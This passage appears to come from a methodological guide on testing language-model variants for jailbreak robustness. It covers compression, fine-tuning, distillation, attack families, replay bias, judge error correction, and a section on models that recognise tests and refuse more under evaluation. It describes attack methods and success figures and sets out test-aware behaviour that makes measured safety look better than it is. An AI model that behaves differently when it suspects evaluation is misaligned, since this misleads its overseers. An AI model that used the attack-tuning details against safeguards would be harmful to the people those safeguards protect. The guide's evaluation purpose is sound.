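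A tester should treat each thinking setting as a variant. Switching thinking on or off changes little else because the weights stay the same, but the model may still reason with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition mathematics problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. A separately trained reasoning model is a larger change. Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning was consistently less safe than the Instruct version in Li and colleagues' tests, and the two differ in their training data as well as in how much they reason.

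### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so every weight changes slightly. The model keeps most of its abilities, but a small change in the probabilities at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared several methods on the same models. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. Another sent 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model write the whole reply. The table shows how much compliance changed from the 16-bit original, in percentage points, for the two models that shifted.

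| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | Build failed | −5.2 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The default method made one model more compliant and another less. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test. Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it didn't get better at recognising harm.

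To test whether any error of that size would have the same effect, Kaya added artificial errors to the weights. Random errors as large as the real ones changed compliance by about zero on average. Doubling the real errors enlarged the shift, and reversing them moved the estimate in the opposite direction. So the particular pattern of rounding matters, and we can't predict the result from the number of bits. The size of the Qwen shift is less certain. Kaya's own hand labels give an estimate of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

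The 8-bit copies are a useful baseline because their overall rates barely changed. Even so, in the test with a supplied opening, the judge's verdict changed on 3–10% of prompts, in both directions. A developer who looks only for prompts where the copy fails and the original didn't would therefore find some in almost any copy, including one that is no less safe overall.

Two other comparisons support testing each copy separately. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of safe answers to 1,067 difficult questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original scored 93.1%, a 4-bit copy made with a method called QUIK scored 93.3%, and a 4-bit AWQ copy scored 89.5%. The two 4-bit copies ranked in the opposite order for Mistral 7B, where the original scored 84.8%, QUIK 76.4% and AWQ 83.1%.

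*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 62 points in an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B and by 68 in a GPTQ copy, while a standard measure of text quality rose. An AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 points, although Kaya's AWQ copy of a model with the same name showed no shift. The two studies used different requests and may have used different software to make their copies. Testers should use the file that people download, since the name of the method isn't enough to identify it.

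The effect of compression can also depend on model size. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that 4-bit rounding raised compliance with harmful requests from 14.7% to 19.0% for Qwen3-4B, and from 56.7% to 77.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. But 42% of the smaller model's responses after compression were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3% before, so part of its rise in compliance may reflect broken text rather than usable help. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. It also reports that retraining a model for low precision tends to weaken safety, while results for rounding after training are mixed.

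Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights instead of rounding them. None of these quantization studies tested pruning, and their results don't carry over to it, because removing a weight affects a model differently from rounding it. Developers often retrain a pruned model to recover lost ability, which adds the risks of fine-tuning.

### Benign fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own harmless data, such as customer questions and good answers. This can accidentally weaken refusals, because the training rewards answering and changes weights that refusals also depend on.

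In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much fine-tuning damages safety and how much that damage varies by chance. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a control experiment, this gave 150 saved models, which they tested on 440 harmful requests.

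Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in every case, but the increase varied between runs that differed only in their seed. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73% of the harmful requests and another with 82%. Part of that gap may come from randomness in the responses, since repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores. Two fine-tuned models could therefore differ by nine points even if their data and method were the same.

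For the control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Training on Llama's answers damaged safety far less, and for Dolly it improved safety after one pass. The damage therefore came mainly from the content of the human-written answers, and the training process itself did little harm.

The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the files it links to lack the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral give their chat versions, so the starting models may have been base models. If so, they had little safety training to lose, and the results are weaker evidence about chat models.

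Fine-tuning through a company's own service may give different results. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the model complied with harmful requests less often. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training, which would hide the effect of the fine-tuning data.

A developer can't test every fine-tuned copy that outsiders will make, but it can make a few itself, using one ordinary dataset and several seeds, and report the range of safety results. This gives customers a rough warning of how their own training might affect safety, though a customer who deploys a fine-tuned model still needs to test that model.

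### Distillation

If a teacher's outputs are mostly worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, the distilled student is trained on many answers and few refusals. A student that starts as a chat model may lose some of its safety training, and one that starts as a base model may never have had any.

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models were generally less safe than the models they came from. In the worst case, attacks that added text to the end of the request succeeded on 7.9% of AdvBench requests against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and on 58.6% against the distilled Llama 70B. But under the stronger version of that attack on SORRY-Bench, the distilled relative of Qwen3-8B was safer, giving unsafe responses 9.0% of the time compared with 16.1% for Qwen3-8B. When the attacker wrote the start of the reply, the two were about equal, at 36.5% for Qwen3-8B and 37.3% for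 the distilled model.

Models compared in this way often differ in several respects. Yang compared DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, and GCG succeeded on 39.0% of AdvBench requests against the distilled model and 0.2% against Meta's. But the distilled model also reasons before it answers, which Meta's doesn't, and different companies did the final training. The gap is large enough to justify testing a distilled model separately, but this comparison can't establish that distillation caused it. A developer could get closer to the cause by adapting Fraser and colleagues' control, training one copy of the student on the teacher's answers and another on the student's own answers to the same questions.

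### Image and audio input

Training a model to accept images or audio may weaken its refusals of ordinary text requests, as fine-tuning can. It also gives attackers another way to attack, because a model that learned to refuse a written request may not refuse the same request in a picture or a recording. *Same Model, Different Weakness* has shown that resistance can depend on whether an attack includes an image.

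Each possibility needs its own comparison. To check for damage to text refusals, a tester can send the same written requests, without images, to the text-only model and its image-capable version. To check the new route, the tester can send the image-capable model each request once as text and once as a picture of that text. A third condition, the written request with an irrelevant picture attached, shows whether the presence of any image changes the model's response.

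For audio, the tester can compare the model's responses to a recording and to its transcript. A model that mishears a harmful request may give a harmless answer, and the tester shouldn't credit that to safety training. Asking the model to transcribe a sample of the recordings would show how often it mishears them.

### Choosing with a limited budget

A tester who can afford only a few variants can choose them in four steps:

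1. Retest the variant that the developer tested, because its published rate may rest on different requests, attacks or judges.
2. Add the most used variant. Download counts and hosting traffic give a rough estimate of use.
3. Add the variant furthest from the one the developer tested. Count the ways in which they differ, and break ties in favour of distillation, fine-tuning, very small size and 4-bit compression.
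4. Add a variant that differs from one already chosen in a single respect, so that a difference in their rates has one likely cause.

Fraser and colleagues likewise recommend changing one variable at a time. Developers sometimes release a suitable pair. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation, reports that this pair, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is one model with and without classifiers. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 would therefore measure the effect of the classifiers.

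Suppose an invented family called Heron has eight variants, and the developer has published results only for the full 30B model with thinking off.

| Heron variant | Share of use | Differences from the developer's tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, 16-bit, thinking off | 15% | None |
| 30B, 16-bit, thinking on | 12% | Reasoning |
| 30B, 4-bit, thinking off | 10% | Compression |
| 8B, 16-bit, thinking off | 8% | Size |
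| 8B, 4-bit, thinking off | 40% | Size, compression |
| 30B, fine-tuned for legal work | 5% | Fine-tuning |
| 30B with image input | 6% | Modality |
| 3B distilled reasoning model, 4-bit | 4% | Size, compression, reasoning, distillation |

With a budget for four models, the tester retests the 30B original and adds the 4-bit 8B copy, which has the most users, and the distilled 3B model, which differs in the most ways. The best fourth choice is the 16-bit 8B model, even though few people use it. It differs from the 30B original only in size and from the 4-bit 8B copy only in compression, so one extra test gives two clean comparisons. (This assumes that the developer trained both sizes in the same way, which the tester should ask about.)

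In a hypothetical test, the attack success rates are 6% for the 30B original, 8% for the 16-bit 8B model, 17% for its 4-bit copy and 35% for the distilled model. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, compression accounts for nine of the 11 points between the original and the 4-bit copy, which is the most used. The developer should then try another quantization method before retraining the 8B model. The result doesn't show that 4-bit compression would raise the 30B model's attack success rate by nine points, because the effect of compression can vary with model size. The tester also can't tell why the distilled model did so badly, because it differs from the original in four ways.

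The claims the tester can make also depend on what "reliable" means. If it means that every variant stays below 10%, the 4-bit 8B copy and the distilled model each disprove the claim. Even if all four models had passed, the claim would still be unproven, because the thinking mode, the 4-bit 30B copy, the legal model and the image model would remain untested. The test report should list these four. If the budget allows a fifth test, the 30B model with thinking on is a good choice because it has 12% of users, requires no new download, and differs from the original in a setting that has changed other models' rates by more than 20 points.

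## Choosing the requests and the attacks

After choosing the models, a tester has to choose the harmful requests and the attacks used to deliver them. A poor choice of either can make a new version look safer than an old one when both are equally easy to jailbreak.

### Requests that would violate a policy

A request belongs in the test only if answering it would violate a policy the tester can cite. The safest way to build a set is to start from the policy. For each prohibited activity, the tester writes several requests and notes which clause an answer would break and what a violating answer would contain. A colleague who hasn't seen these notes then sorts the requests into clear violations, borderline cases and harmless questions. This step checks content validity, which means that the test's items represent what it is supposed to measure.

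The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues inspected had poor content validity. Their writers based them on the usage policies of five large companies, with ten for each of 16 categories, but only one of the ten political requests discussed earlier was a clear violation. Some requests in that category asked whether the model could or would help with a prohibited activity, without asking it to do anything. A model that says it could help with a lobbying campaign and describes in general terms what that involves hasn't produced any campaign material. The original study still reported a success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a success against an explicit ban. Outside the political category, one of the adult content requests asked for tips on using dating apps.

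Sending the plain requests, with no attack, gives an early warning of this problem. The original study counted 52% of the 160 plain requests as successes against one model, Vicuna 7B, and rates in some categories reached 80–94%. Either the models had hardly any safety training in those areas or many of the requests were harmless, and the tester has to read the requests to find out which. The tester should drop any harmless request, whichever models answered it. Dropping requests only because the old model answered them would make that model look safer than it is.

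Every model should get the same mix of topics. Even then, rates for different topics aren't comparable unless the requests are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. If a version answers 20% of fraud requests and 5% of weapons requests, the fraud requests may just have been easier to get past it.

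### Harmless look-alikes

A developer can lower a model's attack success rate by making it refuse more of everything. A tester can detect this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar words. For example, a request to write a phishing email pairs with a request to explain how to recognise one. Some of the harmless requests should also go through the same attacks as the harmful ones, because a model may learn to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. Kaya's compressed Llama model behaved similarly, refusing more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

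In this invented example, two candidate updates have the same attack success rate:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 12% | 6% |
| Update A | 5% | 6% |
| Update B | 5% | 31% |

Update A has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Update B may only refuse more requests overall. Update B's users will probably complain.

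OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that surround the model in its products, so the improvement is in the model itself. But OpenAI built its main set of difficult requests around cases that existing models had handled badly, which put the older models at a disadvantage.

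### Families of attack

Xu and colleagues sort published jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. The names below are slightly simplified.

| Family | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|
| Signal-guided | Probabilities or other internal signals from a model, which guide a search |
| Shuffling | Small changes to the surface of the text |
| Model-written | Another language model that writes and revises the prompts |
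| Multi-turn | Several messages that build on one another |
| Flaw-based | A weakness of the particular model, such as poor handling of some languages |
| Strategy-based | Persuasion or framing that a person designed |
| Template-based | Altered copies of ready-made prompts |

A test needs attacks from several families, since an update can block one family and leave the others working. Using only one attack from each family is also risky. Xu and colleagues class both GCG and AutoDAN as signal-guided, but in Yang's tests Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off resisted GCG and almost always failed against AutoDAN.

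The choice of attacks depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. Most published attacks need only the ability to send messages, so they suit a closed service. Anyone can read the internal signals of an open-weight model, so its test should also include attacks guided by those signals. All prompts should be in the same language, because changing the language can change which model looks safer.

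One condition should involve no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend sending the plain request as many times as the attack gets attempts, and crediting the attack only with what it achieves beyond the plain request.

### Fixed sets, replay and fresh search

A fixed set of attacks takes the least work. Every model gets the same prompts, and another tester can repeat the test exactly. The set can also reveal attacks that newly succeed, if it includes some that failed on the old version. The main danger, as with any public benchmark, is that the developer may have trained the new version on these prompts or similar ones. A private set reduces this danger, and a set written after the new version finished training reduces it further.

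Replaying attacks that worked on an old version favours the new one, even if the developer never trained the new version on those attacks. Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate prompts, each with a 20% chance of working on the old version and an independent 20% chance of working on the new one. The tester keeps the 200 or so that worked on the old version and replays them on the new one, where about 40 succeed. The new version's rate is 20% and the old version's is 100%, although the two are equally vulnerable. Attacks on related models usually overlap more than this, so the bias is often smaller in practice. But testers can't assume it is negligible, since even models trained in the same way can break on different jailbreaks. Replay is still the right test for a developer who needs to know whether an update stops known attacks.

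A fresh search attacks each model separately and adapts to its responses, so neither version gains an advantage from attacks having been developed on another model. A fair comparison requires the same number of messages and scored attempts for each model, the same attacking software or equally skilled people, and the same stopping rule. A search can also be too weak to find anything on either version, in which case it can't rank them. Software that its developers tuned on older models may search less well on newer ones.

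A tester who can afford two searches can learn more by replaying the results of each on the other model. These figures are invented:

| Where the tester found the attacks | Success on old version | Success on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 10% |
| New version | 12% | 38% |

The fresh searches, at 40% and 38%, show almost no improvement. The replay rates are low because the update changed which attacks work, without making working attacks much rarer. A tester who looked only at the top row would wrongly conclude that the new version was 30 points safer.

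When the same attack has to work on many requests, the tester should tune it on one group of requests and score it on another, because an attack scored on the requests used to tune it tends to look stronger than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success on the tuning requests from success on unseen ones, but papers report both under the same name.

OpenAI used both a fixed set and an adaptive test on Astra. Automated attackers that were told to jailbreak GPT models wrote the fixed prompts, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Astra refused far more reliably than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. Using an unfamiliar attacker helps rule out memorisation, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage to the older models.

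The adaptive test is better evidence. Attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training held conversations with the models and changed their strategy in response to the answers. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, so its score is one minus the best-of-$n$ rate. OpenAI plotted the score against $n$, which is more useful than a single figure because a model that does well against a few attempts may do badly against many. Astra also improved on the earlier models on this test. For a deployed service, the cost of a successful attack may be a better measure than any of these rates.

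### One message or a conversation

People who get a refusal can rephrase the request, change the subject for a while or ask for one piece at a time. A single-turn test, with one message and one response, leaves all of this out.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), who both work for Cisco, ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The table lists seven of the models in order of single-turn success rate.

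| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models ranked very differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest rate of the 15 in the single-turn test and the lowest in the multi-turn test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked about equally safe in the single-turn test, but GPT-5.4's rate was more than double that of Claude Opus 4.5 in the multi-turn test.

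The measured difference between variants also depended on the type of test. Turning reasoning on lowered Grok's rate by 10 points in the single-turn test and by 45 in the multi-turn test. Within the GPT-5.4 family, multi-turn attacks succeeded 12.18% of the time on the smaller Mini, 12.61% on the smaller Nano, and about twice as often on the main model.

Comparing models within each test is more reliable than comparing results between the two tests, which used different collections of attacks. The multi-turn rate also counts individual attacks, which averaged 4.8 per conversation, rather than conversations in which the attacker succeeded. All three Nova models had much lower rates in the multi-turn test. An attacker who can send several messages can do everything an attacker with one message can, so the lower rates probably reflect these differences in the attacks or the counting. To isolate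 the effect of conversation, a tester could use the same requests in both tests and give the single-turn attacker as many separate attempts as the multi-turn attacker has messages.

Conley and Chang chose many of their prompts for their difficulty, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing testing process without rechecking them. The results by topic are particularly weak because most rest on five attacks per model.

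Cisco has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In a post about the results, it argues that companies need protection outside the model and says the findings can inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The measurements may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want independent replication, especially to test the claim that no model is safe enough without added protection.

### How success varies with an attack's settings

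A named attack usually has settings that the tester must choose. In PAIR, for example, one language model repeatedly revises a prompt to attack another, and the tester chooses the attacking model's instructions and the number of rounds. Papers often report only the settings that worked best.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should publish the results for every setting they tried, along with two summary measures. Their variant sensitivity measure concerns variants of the attack rather than of the model. It compares the best success rate with the average over all the settings:

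$$\text{variant sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if a few work and most fail. Maple and colleagues tested PAIR on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests, three sets of instructions and up to three rounds:

| Instructions to the attacking model | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
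| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% | 47% | 69% |

The best rate is 69% and the mean of the nine rates is 39.7%, so variant sensitivity is $(69 - 39.7)/69 = 0.425$. The 69% alone would therefore be a poor guide to how PAIR usually performs. The measure depends heavily on which settings are averaged, so two sensitivities are comparable only if they cover the same settings. If only the three-round results are averaged, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls to 0.14, although the attack and the model are the same.

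Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. If $S(v)$ is the set of requests that setting $v$ breaks, and $N$ is the number of requests tested,

$$\text{union coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_v S(v)\right|}{N}$$

This is the any-attack-from-a-set rate, applied to the settings of one attack. The success rates alone aren't enough to calculate it, because the overlap between settings matters. Here is an invented case with five requests:

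| Request | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken | Broken | Refused |
| 2 | Broken | Refused | Refused |
| 3 | Broken | Refused | Refused |
| 4 | Refused | Broken | Broken |
| 5 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Success rate | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Setting A breaks the most requests, at 60%, but B and C both break request 4, which A does not. Four of the five requests break under at least one setting, so union coverage is 80%. It would have been 60% if B and C had broken only requests that A also broke. The mean rate is 40%, which gives a variant sensitivity of 0.33.

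In the PAIR test on Mistral, the three sets of instructions together succeeded on 88% of requests after three rounds, compared with 69% for the best alone. Bijection learning, an attack that hides requests in an invented code, depended more on its settings, with a variant sensitivity of 0.803 on Mistral, compared with 0.425 for PAIR. Maple and colleagues ran it with 36 settings. On Mistral, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, the average setting on 16%, and all the settings together on 100%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 17%, 3% and 43%.

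These results also show why a tester should tune an attack separately for each model. The setting that succeeded on 81% of requests with Mistral succeeded on only 1% with Llama, where other settings reached 17%. Llama would have looked almost immune if it had been tested only with Mistral's best setting.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best rate understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can switch to another setting when one fails. This is a good argument, but trying 36 settings also gives the attacker 36 attempts, and a model that responds partly at random might break on more requests if the tester repeated the best setting 36 times. Their experiments did not include this control, so some of the gap between the best rate and union coverage may come from repetition. When comparing versions, a tester should run the same settings on each, report the best, mean and union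 figures, and add the control if the union figure will affect a decision.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models can tell that a prompt is probably part of a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is easiest to observe when a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. If recognising a test makes a model refuse more often, its measured attack success rate will be lower than in ordinary use. A comparison between two versions is then biased if one recognises tests more often than the other.

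Suppose that two versions each answer 20% of harmful requests when they don't recognise a test and 5% when they do. If the old version recognises 10% of test prompts and the new one recognises 50%, the measured rates are

$$0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 18.5\%$$

for the old version and

$$0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 12.5\%$$

for the new one. The new version looks six points safer, but an attacker who didn't trigger any suspicion would succeed equally often on both.

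There is some evidence that newer models mention tests more often. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared three training stages of the 32B Olmo Think models on two sets of harmful requests. The models mentioned being tested about equally often after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, but substantially more often after the final reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1. According to Bharadwaj's post on the Alignment Forum, a study by Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. One of its comparisons was between Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, so some of the rise in safety score between those two versions may come from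 better recognition of tests.

For closed models, OpenAI's system card gives figures from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. At the same level of reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, for this comparison. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in its own tests, which simulated coding tasks from its staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%.

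Awareness doesn't rise with every release. Forkast, a news site, reports earlier Apollo figures of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The two figures for GPT-5.5, 43% and 27.7%, suggest that the rate depends heavily on the test and the checkpoint, so a tester shouldn't infer a trend from separate rounds of testing. None of these OpenAI or Apollo figures come from jailbreak tests, so we can't use them to estimate how large the bias is in such tests.

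The direction of the bias is uncertain too. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) reports that models from three families scored safer on safety benchmarks after further training on documents about how evaluations work. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that pushing a model's internal state towards test awareness could make it comply more, and that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

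How the model interprets the test may explain part of this. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) separated cases in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning described a test of its abilities from those in which it described a test of its limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it mentioned a test of its abilities. When the researchers inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, 10 of the 11 remarks shifted compliance in the expected direction.

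It is also hard to remove a model's awareness of being tested without changing anything else. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues identified neurons in QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, that were linked to mentions of being tested, and held their activity at its usual level. Mentions almost disappeared and refusals fell, but refusals also fell from 56.5% to 46.4% on requests where the model hadn't mentioned a test before the change. The missing mentions accounted for only 4–10% of the total fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, so the lower refusal rate doesn't reliably show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

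A tester can make a test harder to recognise by modelling the requests on real conversations instead of using well-known benchmark questions. Where the reasoning is visible, the tester should report how often each version mentions a test and compare the versions again on the cases where neither does. OpenAI made this comparison for misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious incidents than Sol. The comparison misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. To check for these, the tester can send the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use. If the new version's advantage is smaller in the ordinary-looking form, some of it probably came from recognising the test.

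## Judging whether a response counts as a success for the attacker

A test of several models can produce tens of thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so most testers use another language model as the judge. The judge may misapply the success criterion, and the criterion itself may not fit the harm the tester cares about.

### What counts as a success

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, sometimes couldn't reproduce the attack success rates reported in papers. As Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, one reason is that researchers define success differently. Some count any response without an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim.

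A tester can choose between three criteria, listed here from lenient to strict:

- Not a refusal: the model didn't decline the request.
- Harmful content: the response contains something harmful, whether or not it helps with the request.
- Useful help: the response gives specific help with the original request.

Suppose the request is for an email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords. The table shows how each criterion classifies three possible responses.

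| Response | Not a refusal | Harmful content | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request in other words and stops | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Argues that careless customers deserve to lose their money, but contains no email | Success | Success | Failure |
| Apologises, warns that fraud is illegal, then supplies a convincing email | Success | Success | Success |

The attack success rate on these three responses is 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the criterion. The apology in the last response could also cause a judge that searches for refusal phrases to wrongly count it as a refusal, even though the model supplied the email.

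For fraud or weapons, useful help is usually the right criterion, because the harm comes from what the user does with the answer. For harassment, the text itself does the harm, so a complete message that someone could send is enough. The MLCommons benchmark gives each response two scores, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. In most categories, the top score on either counts as a violation, so the response that blames the customers would count. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, is stricter. It required specific, actionable help relevant to the original request, so harmful help with some other task counted as a failure for the attacker.

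Even this criterion doesn't require the help to be correct, and Timm and colleagues didn't check whether it was. Checking feasibility as the GAO investigators did would be impractical for thousands of responses.

Which version looks safer can depend on the criterion for success. Rewarding a model for the most helpful answer that stays within policy, as OpenAI proposes, would probably make it refuse less often. Counting non-refusals as successes would then make it look worse than its predecessor, even if it gave attackers less help. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) counts only responses that are both non-refusing and harmful, so its success rate isn't comparable with plain non-refusal rates from other studies.

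### How judge errors change the measured rate

Let $\alpha$ again be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

True successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the responses, and the judge counts $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ of them. Failures make up the remaining $1 - \alpha$, and the judge wrongly counts $\text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$. The expected measured rate is the sum:

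$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models appear to differ in vulnerability. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each model, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The table shows the results for 100 responses from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
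|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| True successes counted | 45 | 38 |
| Failures wrongly counted | 15 | 8 |
| Measured rate | 60% | 46% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

Model B looks 14 points safer than Model A, although the two are equally vulnerable. The judge makes more false positives on Model A and misses more successful attacks on Model B. Its overall accuracy is the same on both models, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the problem.

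If the tester knows the error rates, solving the formula for $\alpha$ removes the bias:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives $(0.60 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.50$ for Model A and $(0.46 - 0.16)/(0.76 - 0.16) = 0.50$ for Model B. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the judge's error rates estimated from responses that people have labelled.

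### Why each variant needs its own error rates

Measuring the judge's errors on one model and using them to correct the results for every model can make comparisons less accurate. In the example above, applying Model A's error rates to Model B would give a corrected rate of $(0.46 - 0.30)/0.60 = 27\%$, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which shared error rates made a comparison worse. The data were answers to exam questions, so the true results were known. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a difference between TPR and FPR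 of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so when that number is small, a small error in any of the estimates becomes a large one. Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model:

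$$\text{estimate} = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{all}} - j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the success rate in the human-labelled sample, $j_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's rate on that sample, and $j_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on the remaining responses. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on the human labels. For the biology questions, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

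Judges make different errors on different models partly because models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a 27B Gemma model. Models in the same family can also differ in style. A reasoning variant may write much longer answers, and a heavily compressed copy may produce repetitive text that a judge mistakes for compliance.

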